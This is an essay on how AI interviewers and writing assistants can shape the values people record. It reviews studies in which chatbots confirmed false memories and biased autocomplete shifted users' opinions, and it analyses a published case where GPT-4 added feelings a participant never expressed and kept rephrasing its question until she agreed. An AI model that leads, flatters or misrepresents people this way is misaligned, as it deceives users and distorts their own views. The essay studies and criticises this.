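Most of the later work has been about what to do with people's values once you have them. The Meaning Alignment Institute's December 2024 essay on "model integrity" starts from the thought that you may want compliance from an assistant but would want integrity from a co-founder. In June 2025 the institute proposed AI "market intermediaries", which would bargain with companies on behalf of large groups of customers and pay the companies according to how much the customers benefited, by the customers' own values. Two months later it was recruiting testers for a social app for research on that idea. In February 2026 it published a post on Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, the document describing how the model should behave.

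The most ambitious piece is the 2025 paper on full-stack alignment, by Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and a large group of co-authors. It argues that aligning an AI with its operator isn't enough if the operator's own incentives are bad, so AI systems and institutions need to be aligned with people's values together. The paper gives attentional policies as one example of a "thick model of value", a way of recording values that is based on a particular view of what a value is. Other examples include requiring that a value come from dealing with real moral situations, or that it improve on an earlier value.

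Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. They list as an open question how to tell whether an AI is giving someone genuine moral help or subtly manipulating them. Their evidence on interviewing is still the 2023 trial, which tried a sensible method on 500 Americans but had no comparison group that answered different questions in the same interview.

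### Hopes, and the hope behind them

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic's AI interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries, in 70 languages, about their hopes and fears. It asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI might develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. Everyone got the same main questions, and the interviewer adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then sorted each person's main wish into a single category.

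Many people began by talking about productivity but mentioned other things when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible. Anthropic reports that automating e-mails "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family". By writing "in actuality", Anthropic assumes that the second answer was the true one all along. It does not say how many people shifted in this way. In the final count, 18.8% mainly wanted to do better work and 11.1% mainly wanted free time.

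There is a good case that the probing uncovered something people already valued. Someone asked what AI should do will naturally name a task, and may have no reason to mention what that task keeps them from doing. Some of the answers also refer to real events, which the interviewer can't have produced. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother "last Tuesday". A software engineer in Japan remembered leaving work on time and picking up a daughter from daycare.

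On the other hand, when someone asks what larger hope lies behind your e-mails, you have to name something beyond getting through them. Family is an answer that nobody will ask you to defend, and few people would say that they'd watch more television. The interviewer could also have gone on to ask what more time with his family would make possible for a father. He might say that he wants his children to know him, or that he doesn't want to end up like his own father. All of these answers could be true, and the one recorded as his main wish depends on when the interviewer stops asking.

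Many people care about their families anyway, so my best guess is that the probing uncovered this concern but may have produced its ranking. A person can want to do excellent work and also want to be home for dinner. If the follow-up asks what the work is ultimately for, and the analysis counts only one main wish per person, it will probably count the wish to be home for dinner.

Anthropic could test this by asking half of the participants what their wish would make possible, asking the other half to say more, and counting how many in each group mention family. It could also ask people what they did the last time they finished early. Their answers wouldn't be conclusive, because some people aren't free to act on what they want. A freelance software engineer in France said that AI hadn't changed the ratio of work to rest at all, which may reflect the market more than the engineer's values.

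Anthropic does discuss a related problem, which is that people may have dwelt on tensions between their hopes and fears because the interviewer asked for hopes first and then for developments that would go against them. It replies that if question order were the whole explanation, the links between paired hopes and fears should be about equally strong, but they ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the baseline. This is a fair reply about question order, but there is no similar evidence about the follow-ups.

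Two participants have published their conversations, which show what the probing was like. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a visual-effects artist wishes for an assistant that would plan things without being asked. The interviewer asks for "the larger hope" behind this. The artist doesn't really offer one, and says they would be more organised, forget less and not have to order their own groceries. The interviewer then supplies one, suggesting that the deeper goal is to "free up mental bandwidth" for work that matters, and asks whether that sounds right. "Yeah," says the artist, who then talks about how hard life is with ADHD and wanting genuine help.

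The interviewer's guess had some basis, because the artist had mentioned passions and a career, but "mental bandwidth" was the interviewer's phrase. It also appears in Anthropic's published findings, in a summary of what roughly a third of people wanted. One transcript can't show how the phrase got there, but anyone analysing such interviews should check who used a phrase first before counting it as something people said.

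The other conversation, in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, went better. A software developer complains that small tasks keep them from the important part of their projects. The interviewer asks what handing those tasks over would free them to do, and the developer says they want to be the conductor of a symphony. The developer came up with the image but used the word "conductor" only once in the interview, while the interviewer used it in six later messages. Three months later, the developer wrote that they still wanted to be the conductor. The word may have suited them from the start, or they may have held on to it because they kept hearing it.

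### How questions lead

A question can lead by assuming something, as "What's the larger hope?" assumes there is one. It can also lead by naming one possibility out of many, as Denise's chatbot did when it asked whether she would miss her patients. Praise leads too, because it shows people what kind of answer to give more of, and the interviewer in both transcripts praises nearly everything. An interview can also be slanted before it begins. For its test on professionals, Anthropic included the researchers' hypotheses about each group in the instructions the AI used to plan the interview. Human researchers reviewed the plan, but it would be safer to use an interviewer that doesn't know what anyone expects to find.

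An experiment on chatbot interviewers suggests how strong such effects can be, although it is about memory, not values. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery at a shop. The participants played Pac-Man for a few minutes and were then randomly assigned to four groups of 50. One group answered no questions at this stage. Another filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. A third got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and the fourth got them from a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on each answer.

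One of the false questions was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. If a participant said yes, the GPT-4 chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details.

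All four groups then answered the same questions about what they had seen. This table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group reported remembering:

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions beforehand | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

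The misleading questions led to false memories even on a paper form. Asking them through a scripted chatbot instead made no clear difference, since the gap could easily be chance, but adding the comments did. People who got the comments were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the first group, and they were still more confident a week later. One participant told the chatbot they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match the records, and the participant later reported having seen one.

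The first group's errors nearly doubled in a week, although its members had seen only the final questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confuse what they saw with what they later heard or imagined. The final questions mentioned details such as the tattoo, so even a neutrally worded question may add to what people later remember.

The 36.4% figure can't be taken as the rate at which chatbots implant values, because the researchers designed this chatbot to mislead, whereas most elicitation chatbots are merely agreeable. People may also hold on to their values more firmly than to details of a stranger's robbery. But the video could show that there was no car, whereas Ruth has no comparable record for checking what she values.

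The experiment matters most for asking about personal history, because that relies on memory. Suppose the chatbot asks Ruth about the time she stood up to a manager for a patient, and she half remembers something like it. If the chatbot then praises her courage and explains what it shows about her, she may leave with a clearer memory than she had before, and that memory will look like evidence from her own past. A safer chatbot would ask what happened without praising her.

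### Three questions rewritten

The first two questions below come from the published interviews, with the first slightly shortened. The third is the one Denise got.

| Leading question | What it supplies | More open version |
|---|---|---|
| Is the deeper goal to free up mental bandwidth? | A goal, and the claim that it is deeper | You mentioned worrying about forgetting things. What happened the last time you forgot something? |
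| What made it feel like you were staying in the conductor role? | The conclusion that the session went as the developer would like | How did that session go, from start to finish? |
| Would you miss seeing the patients your work helps? | Patients, and the idea that she would miss something | What would be different about your week if you took the job? |

The rewritten questions are open but specific. "What do you value?" is more open than any of them, but people mostly answer it with slogans. Asking about a particular day gives them something to describe, and the chatbot can then ask what they were paying attention to at the time.

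Open questions take longer, and some people freeze when asked one. When that happens, it is reasonable to offer possibilities, provided they don't all favour the same conclusion. The chatbot could tell Denise that some people in her position would miss the patients, some would miss their colleagues and some would be glad to get away from both, and ask whether any of that sounds like her. This still leads her a little, so the chatbot should record that it raised the possibilities.

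The interview should also make it easy to say that there is nothing more to find. If the visual-effects artist only wants to stop forgetting things, the interviewer should write that down and move on.

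## Deciding who writes the first draft

The chatbot wrote Denise's note for her. She could instead have written two lines of her own before seeing any AI wording, or typed the note in a box that offered to complete her sentences. In experiments, this choice has affected what people say and sometimes what they think afterwards.

### The case for letting the AI go first

Writing about yourself is hard. Ruth could talk about her patients for two evenings, but given a blank page and asked what she values, she might write "patients come first" and stop. With a draft, she could at least say what was wrong with it. If Taylor is right, someone else's phrase can sometimes show a person what a confused feeling was about.

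Some people need more help than Ruth does. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a first-person account of an AI-powered communication aid for people who have difficulty speaking. Someone who produces words slowly may reasonably want an AI to build a sentence from three or four of them. The paper cites earlier research in which people's sense of owning AI-generated text grew mainly with their influence over it, and matching the AI's style to theirs wasn't enough.

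Many people who can write well enough on their own also like AI drafts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people did personal writing tasks such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote some texts alone. For the others, they listed a few details, received an AI draft of about 150 words and edited it to sound like themselves. Afterwards, 58 said they would prefer to edit a draft in future, 20 would rather write alone, and 3 would use the draft unedited. Participants also found editing somewhat less effortful than writing alone.

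Baumler and colleagues measured style with a model trained to recognise texts by the same author. By this measure, editing moved the AI's drafts towards each person's own style but left them closer to the AI's. Yet participants thought the edited drafts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone. The measure may pick up features that nobody cares about, and it compared different kinds of text, such as someone's edited vows with their unaided apology. Still, the result suggests that people can feel a text represents their style even when an AI wrote much of it.

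Leftover AI style may be harmless in a wedding speech, but in a statement of values it is harder to separate from content. One participant cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Baumler and colleagues count this as removing flowery language, but it also removed the claim that the man was generous, which a less careful editor might have left in. Similarly, the word "meaningful" in Denise's note looks like polish, but by Sunday it could be a reason to turn down a job.

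### Typing with suggestions on the screen

Autocomplete is a compromise in which the person does the writing and can ignore the AI, but its suggestions can still sway what people write and the views they report afterwards. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set to argue one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side. Surveyed afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

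Some of the same researchers followed this up with two preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 2,582 participants. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and got no suggestions. Everyone then took a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

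Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the suggestions moved people nearly half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale. That is about a quarter of the way from "not sure" (3) to "yes" (5). The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments can't be the whole explanation. Seeing them in the middle of your own sentence seems to add something, although the suggestions also appeared repeatedly, while the list appeared only once.

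About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. They chose to decline the suggestions, so they aren't a random sample, but many of them probably disagreed with the AI. A values tool that saved only the words a person typed would therefore not exclude the AI's influence.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant asked about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the AI added that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw the suggestions moved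 from their earlier positions towards those in the suggestions, while those who wrote alone didn't.

About three-quarters of the participants with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers measured attitudes soon after participants wrote, so the shift in their attitudes may have worn off within a week, or it may have grown in people who use such tools every day.

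### Agreeing before thinking

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant, then played each session back to the writer, pausing to ask what they had been thinking.

People normally start an essay by searching their memory. These participants did too, but a suggestion appeared whenever they stopped typing for a second or two, which is when a writer is trying to think. One of them said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

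Next they checked whether they agreed, which took less effort than coming up with something themselves. It didn't take much for them to accept a suggestion. One participant had meant to write mostly about the positives of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others were impressed by the prose. Finally they made the suggestion their own by changing a few words and adding examples from their lives. Even people who rejected a suggestion often went on to argue against it, so the AI still determined what they wrote about.

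The participants felt in full control throughout. One noticed drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, since it was always possible to take things back. They could take back any sentence, but they had no say in which ideas the AI offered, and they couldn't get back the time they had spent reading those ideas instead of finding their own.

This process could easily distort a statement of values, because almost any phrase about values is easy to agree with. Suppose Ruth types "What matters most to me on the ward is" and pauses, and the text box suggests "treating every patient with dignity". She could hardly object to that, and it reminds her of the time she found a screen for a man who was crying in a corridor, so she adds that story. The statement now contains a true story in her own words, but she never mentions the woman who waited two hours.

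The example also shows a weakness in the best of the five tests, in which people say what a change corrected. Someone with fourteen years on a ward can find a real memory to support nearly any decent value. The memory is better evidence if she mentioned it before the AI named the value, so a designer needs a record of which came first.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their results don't independently confirm it. The odds that a person wrote about a topic were about four times as high if they had seen a suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only text they had typed themselves. Both figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because an assistant that continues your sentence will suggest loneliness if you have just started writing about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned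 the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

The timings also fit the interviews. On average, the AI supplied about 31% of the text but cut writing time by only about 7.5%, presumably because people spent much of the remaining time reading suggestions.

None of this establishes how attitudes change. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind. The cause would matter for values. If it is fresh arguments, the effect might fade within days. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, Denise could strengthen the effect each time she rereads a saved note.

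### Warnings, and a chart of the AI's values

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, telling people about the assistant's bias, did not reduce the shift. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others straight after it. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

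The interviews suggest why. A warning tells people to watch for slanted sentences, but each sentence may be reasonable while the slant comes from the ideas left out. A message afterwards reaches people after they have built an argument and added their own examples.

This weakens disclosure as a test of someone's values. If Ruth learns that the chatbot supplied her phrase and still holds to it, that may not show the value is hers, because participants who learned of the AI's bias also kept their shifted opinions. Their debriefing was general, though, and it may work better to show someone exactly which of their ideas first appeared in a suggestion. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also wonder whether people need the warning in the moment, next to the suggestion.

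A different kind of disclosure worked better. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the US to write two short texts with autocomplete, on topics such as a favourite food, a favourite festival or a request to the boss for two weeks' leave. Before writing, one group saw bar charts of how GPT-4o had answered 15 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family, work and religion are. The AI supplied 24% of this group's final text, compared with 36% for people who saw no charts. The group's texts were also less alike, and about 60% of them included personal stories or specifics, compared with 39% without the charts.

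The result is shaky. Two further groups saw the AI's values, one of them alongside their own answers, and neither relied significantly less on the AI or wrote more distinctive texts. The successful group was also the only one that hadn't filled in a values survey before writing, so skipping the survey may have been what helped. The survey may have tired people out or put them in the mood for ticking boxes. The fairest test of the charts is to compare only people who took the survey, and among them, seeing the charts had no significant benefit.

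That is awkward for an elicitation dialogue, because people draft a statement of values right after spending some time answering questions about their values.

If the charts did help, it may be because they gave people something to do. To follow a warning, you have to discount what you read, which is difficult when it seems fair. The charts present the AI as having its own outlook, which may remind you that it doesn't know how your family celebrates Diwali and that you need to add this yourself. In line with this, people relied less on the AI the further their social values were from those in the charts. The task also made it easy to add something, since most people have more to say about their favourite food than about fracking, and the researchers had advertised for personal stories.

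The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Gao and colleagues counted how much AI text people kept and didn't test whether their attitudes changed. In the autocomplete experiments, attitudes shifted even among people who kept no AI text. The assistants also differed. Gao's wasn't promoting a position, and most of its suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts, while the autocomplete assistants pushed one opinion throughout. It remains an open question whether a chart of an AI's values would protect anyone's attitudes from an assistant that pushes one opinion.

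### Writing first

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of reasons supporting a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the rest had to save three ideas of their own before they could use it.

The people who began alone had ideas that overlapped less with the AI's. They also felt more like the authors, scoring 5.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0. They took about two minutes longer and produced more ideas on average, 5.6 compared with 3.9, though with so few people the difference in ideas could be chance. Some of the lower overlap is unavoidable, because people can't copy ideas they haven't seen. That suits a values dialogue, where the designer wants a few ideas that can't have come from the AI.

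The experiment also complicates the argument that AI drafts help people who lack confidence. Participants who had the AI from the start became less confident in their own creativity, while the others' confidence stayed about the same. In their comments, 15 people said the AI had made them less confident or lazier, and 13 said it had helped them come up with or develop ideas. An AI draft may give an unconfident writer a better text but leave them more convinced that they can't write.

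Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to an AI. That way, he told Science News, "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine."

The seed can still get lost if the AI then edits the text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares AI edits of people's essays with the revisions people would have made themselves. People's own revisions were small and varied, while AI edits were much larger and shifted all the essays in the same direction, whichever model made them. Heavy AI use also turned essays that argued for or against something into neutral ones. If Denise wrote "I'd feel like a sellout", an AI asked to tidy it up might return "I want my career to align with my values", which is smoother but leaves out what bothers her.

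An AI can help without taking over the wording. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes a tool that attaches AI comments to particular passages of a writer's text, and reports that this gave writers a greater sense of agency and ownership. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people's texts were most similar to the AI's when they had seen a complete answer, and less similar when they had seen an outline. The same paper also tested a live indicator of how similar a person's text was to the AI's. Participants found it useful for deciding when to paraphrase. Paraphrasing lowers the score, but the result is still what one person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues called "the same ideas, but just written differently."

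### From opinions to values

These experiments dealt with policy opinions, health claims and short personal texts. The attitude shifts all came from assistants that researchers had deliberately biased, whereas an ordinary elicitation chatbot isn't instructed to persuade anyone. Bhat and colleagues argue that even a neutral assistant has to offer some ideas and leave out others, so it should interrupt people's thinking in much the same way. That is plausible, but researchers would need separate experiments to find out whether a neutral conversation partner shifts people's values at all and, if so, how far and in which direction.

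A chatbot also differs from autocomplete by waiting until the person presses send. This should help, because Ruth can finish her thought first. But when the chatbot replies, "It sounds as though you value dignity. Is that right?", she is back to judging someone else's sentence.

People's long-held values may also be harder to change than their views on genetically modified crops, though perhaps their views on trade-offs they have never had to make are not.

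### A drafting order

Nobody in these experiments was writing a statement of their own values, so every step below is untested for that purpose. Evidence from other kinds of writing supports some of the steps, and the others are only inferences from how suggestions seem to work.

1. **Ask for a few rough lines with all suggestions turned off.** Denise could say what bothers her about the job and describe one occasion when it mattered. Fragments and voice notes are fine. Qin and colleagues' experiment supports this for health arguments.
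2. **Save those lines unchanged, with the time.** Later, anyone can check which ideas came before the AI's. This is an inference, and no experiment here tried it.
3. **Let the AI ask and comment, but not complete sentences or rewrite.** Research on essays and other writing supports this.
4. **If the person wants wording, offer several short options beside the text.** They should express different values, and at least one should be plain or unflattering. Bhat and colleagues recommend alternatives and a sidebar for suggestions that could change a writer's direction, but they didn't test either.
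5. **Have the person write the final version from their own lines, with any borrowed phrases marked.** The marking is a guess. It is more specific than the warnings that failed, which is the main reason to hope that it would work better.
6. **Tell people about the AI's leanings because they are entitled to know.** A designer shouldn't count this as protection, since warnings failed for opinions and the evidence for charts is weak.

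Someone who can't start a draft should still get one. The AI can ask for three or four words, a name, or a yes-or-no answer about a particular day, and write two or three short drafts that differ in what they treat as important. It should add as little as possible to what the person supplied, and the record should show that the AI wrote the first draft.

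## Turning answers into a written statement

No matter who writes the first lines, an AI may still have to condense a whole conversation into a short statement, and outsiders seldom see both. Klingefjord and colleagues published the full transcript of an interview from their 2023 trial along with the values card that GPT-4 wrote, so readers can compare the two in one case.

### From the conversation to the card

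The participant chose the question from the Christian girl who was considering an abortion. She answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. A language model rated her answer the most ideological of all the first answers to this question.

The chatbot twice asked for a story from her own life. The second time, she described thinking she was pregnant in college. She was already a Christian but "more concerned about myself", and she would have had an abortion. Since then she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what she attends to when she reflects on such changes, she said she thinks of how others would feel. She also remembered how scared and worried she had been, and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome. Two questions later, she said the Bible tells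 Christians what to do in almost any circumstance.

GPT-4 then produced a card with the title "Religious Adherence". Its summary is that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs, and below that are four things to look out for. This table sets each part beside the closest thing she had said:

| On the card | Closest words from the participant | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Title and summary: adhering to religious beliefs | "Do what Jesus would want you to do" | Her religion became any religion |
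| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | "the Bible will tell us how for just about any circumstance" | The Bible became "religious beliefs" |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing | None. The feelings she described were fear, worry and, when the chatbot suggested it, confidence | Both feelings are new |
| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | "it does help me be more aligned in my values" | Little, but the chatbot had used "aligned" first |
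| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | "I did not fully consider the full outcome of my actions" | The outcome of her own choice became the outcome of disobeying a religion |

The feelings "loyalty" and "blessing" have no source in the conversation. They may come from an earlier interview with someone else, because the study's software compared each new card with existing ones and, if two seemed to express the same value, showed the participant the existing card. If that didn't happen here, GPT-4 made them up.

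The card leaves out her fear, her concern for how others would feel and her change of mind. Only she could have described these. Someone who had followed a religion since childhood without ever doubting it could have received the same card.

Some of the damage came earlier, in the chatbot's running summaries. After she said that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions, it told her that she reflects on "the full outcomes of your actions" when she makes decisions, which turned a regret into a habit. It also told her that she had been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", although she hadn't described any struggle. She corrected neither remark. Perhaps she does consider outcomes now because she once failed to, but the chatbot never asked her whether she does.

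The card is weak even by the method's own standard, because most of its lines restate the title instead of naming things to look for. Another card in the paper, "Honest Exchange", is much better. Someone who lives by it looks for chances to let the other person share what they know.

### The participant's objection

When the chatbot asked whether the card was accurate, she replied, "Yes exactly. As long as the person is a Christian." She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her personal values and wouldn't guide interactions with all users, and asked if she was satisfied with it. "No," she said, and repeated that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asked whether the card reflected what she would want if she considered only her own interactions with ChatGPT.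 "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she answered, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied, but the transcript shows no change to this one. She had stated the same condition three times. The chatbot instead narrowed its question until she could say yes.

The chatbot's assurance that the card wouldn't apply to people of other religions was also misleading. The trial was meant to gather many people's values into one shared guide for training AI models, and the chatbot's first message had asked her to help decide how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's. The card refers to "the user", which could be anyone, so she was right that it might apply to people of other religions. GPT-4 generated the assurance, so it may not be what the researchers would have told her.

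There is still a fair case for the card. She first responded "Yes exactly", and her later objection was about whom the card should apply to, not about loyalty or blessing. Klingefjord and colleagues regard it as a substantial reduction in ideology, and it is more usable than her opening statement. An AI could use it to help a Christian decide whether to forgive her brother, whereas "you would be committing murder" settles only one question. A believer might also be content with a plain card about following her religion and prefer to keep the college story private.

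The researchers could have recorded her condition without agreeing to act on it, since no one could expect them to train a public chatbot to tell Buddhists that their religion is false. Her final yes included that condition, so it can't count as approval of a card that lacks it. The study later ranked her card below one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which sounds a lot like the story her card had left out.

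### Repeating and adding

Counsellors were restating people's words long before chatbots did. Motivational interviewing, which William Miller introduced in the 1980s for people with alcohol problems, helps people who are ambivalent about a change find their own reasons for making it. Much of the counsellor's work is reflective listening, which means saying back to clients some of what they have just said. The coding manual from CASAA (2015), an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, distinguishes simple reflections, which add little or no meaning to the client's words, from complex reflections, which add a substantial amount.

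In one of the manual's examples, a client complains about someone's third speeding ticket in three months, which will push up their insurance. "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection, while "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one, because the client hadn't said their patience had run out.

The boundary is not sharp. The manual counts "You are angry and frustrated" as complex when the client has said only that they are tired of being told what to do and that nobody understands how difficult things are. Whether a word adds anything depends on what the person has already said, so a chatbot's designer can't rely on a list of safe words.

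Adding meaning isn't a fault in itself. Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling*, describe reflective listening as a form of hypothesis testing. The counsellor offers a guess, and even a wrong guess can help, because people often get clearer about what they think by correcting it. They call a wrong guess that helps in this way a "foul tip". The friend who talks to Joe in Taylor's example is also offering a guess. The Christian participant's objection revealed something important about her faith and could have been just as productive, but the chatbot defended its wording instead of using her correction.

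According to Resnicow and colleagues, motivational interviewing is also persuasive at its core, since the counsellor usually hopes the client will do something specific, such as stop smoking or take a useful test. Counsellors choose which remarks to reflect, on the principle that people are more likely to act on thoughts they have voiced themselves. A chatbot could therefore steer people using only their own words. If Ruth's hospital wanted her as a manager, its chatbot could repeat what she said about the rota and ignore what she said about sitting with frightened patients.

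Resnicow and colleagues recommend a neutral version for decisions that depend on a patient's own values, such as whether to have a test for Huntington's disease. This version puts less emphasis on building up reasons for change. They think double-sided reflections, which repeat both halves of a conflict, may be especially suitable for these decisions. A chatbot could tell Ruth that she doesn't want to leave scared patients but also wants the ward to have enough nurses.

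Complex reflections are therefore most useful during the conversation, as guesses that the person can correct. The written statement should be closer to a simple reflection. CASAA counts a summary as simple if the clinician doesn't use it to add a point or a direction, and that is a good standard for a values card too.

### How language models reflect

Language models tend to add meaning to what people say, at least when acting as counsellors. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, took 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients and had three models write their own replies to the same patient remarks. At least 96% of the models' reflections were complex, meaning they went beyond repeating or rephrasing the patient's words, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The psychiatrist's replies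 had a median length of 7 words, while the models' medians ranged from 27 to about 46.

One patient, whose father drank heavily, said that they had never smoked or drunk before graduating and had been "more into sports". The psychiatrist said, "Okay." One model told the patient that this had been a very conscious choice to go in a different direction from their father. Another said it sounded like "a real commitment to your health and well-being". Both could be true, but the patient hadn't said either. In an elicitation dialogue, "commitment to health" might well have ended up on the patient's card, even if they had just liked sports.

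The 96% figure probably overstates how often an ordinary chatbot adds meaning. Jha and colleagues prompted the models to do motivational interviewing well, and complex reflections raise the score while a well-timed "yeah" earns nothing. When a reply contains both simple and complex reflections, coders record only the complex one, which favours long replies. The paper also cites an earlier study in which only 24–31% of three Chinese models' reflections were complex. Still, Jha and colleagues describe their own models' rate as unnaturally high.

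People may not notice anything odd about such replies. In a separate test with practice transcripts, two psychiatrists tried to tell whether a human or a model had written the therapist's lines. They were right 56% of the time, less than the 67% they would have scored by always answering "AI".

Instructions can change how often a model makes simple reflections, though perhaps not by much. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, warn that a model that makes too few may miss details of a client's work or personal life. With a tailored prompt, GPT-4 made slightly more simple reflections, but still fewer than human therapists. A designer can also ask for one directly, as a prompt in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) does, giving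 the model the manual's definition of a simple reflection.

### Several voices in place of one summary

A more radical response is to abandon the single summary. In *InnerPond*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026) start from a psychological theory that a self consists of several voices, which can disagree. They recruited 17 young adults in South Korea who were each choosing between two careers, and asked about their personality, work values, strengths, weaknesses and options. A language model used their answers to write roughly ten "inner voices" for each person, such as "Myself, Seeking Stability". Each voice belonged to one of the two careers or to both.

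Each voice appeared on the screen as a lotus leaf in a pond. All the leaves were grey and the same size at first, so none looked more important. Participants could rewrite, delete or add voices, talk to one of them, or pick two and watch them talk to each other. In an early design, the voices debated in a sort of arena, but the researchers dropped it because it implied that one had to win.

Participants corrected the wording. One changed "economic stability" to "economic abundance". Another felt that "Longing for the Prestige of Professorship" made her sound as if she were "thirsting for social recognition", when she just thought it was an honourable job. Twelve people added their own voices, including one who wrote "Believing in Myself" to balance a voice expressing anxiety about being ordinary. People probably find it easier to object to one statement out of ten than to the only one they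 are offered.

However, nine of the 17 kept every voice the AI had written, and most of the others removed only one or two. The voices may have been accurate, or people may accept almost any reasonable description of themselves. One man at first denied that "Lacking Expertise" applied to him. After talking to it, he thought that perhaps he did have an anxious voice and had been too busy to notice. The conversation may have clarified how he saw himself, but the researchers had designed the voices to hold their position when challenged, which may also have influenced him.

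Jeon and colleagues built InnerPond to explore a design, not to prove that it works, and they had no comparison group using a single chatbot. Ten voices are also a lot to keep in mind, and they can show someone what pulls them each way without showing which way they would go. A written statement can borrow more modestly from InnerPond by presenting several descriptions as provisional and leaving a conflict in place when the person hasn't resolved it.

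### Rewriting the card

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step would have prevented a fault in the published card or its transcript.

1. Start with quotations. The AI first collects the person's own sentences about the value and keeps them whole. Matching single words isn't enough, because the participant did use the words "full outcome", but in a sentence about what she had failed to consider.
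2. Mark every word the person didn't use first. Towards the end of the interview, she spoke of new possibilities and the right path, and of being more confident and more aligned. All of these expressions came from the chatbot's questions, so the marks should also cover words that a person has merely repeated.
3. Keep conditions and conflicts, even when they make the statement less tidy.
4. Offer two or three rival wordings that express different values, and "none of these".
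5. Change the text after every objection. If the designers can't accept the change, the AI should explain why and record the objection beside the statement. It shouldn't keep asking until it gets a yes.

For the Christian participant, the rival wordings might be:

- I protect life because it is "sacred to God".
- When I don't know what to do, I "look to the bible for guidance".
- When I have a hard choice to make, I "think of how others would feel and not just focus on myself".
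- None of these.

She might well pick the one about protecting life, since that is where she began. If so, the AI should write it down, even though it is closer to a rule than to something she looks out for. Suppose, though, that she picked the one about thinking of others. A draft card could then look like this, with her words in quotation marks:

| Part | Draft | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
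| Title | "not just focus on myself" | Nothing |
| When it applies | When ChatGPT advises "fellow Christians" who are considering an abortion | The limit to abortion |
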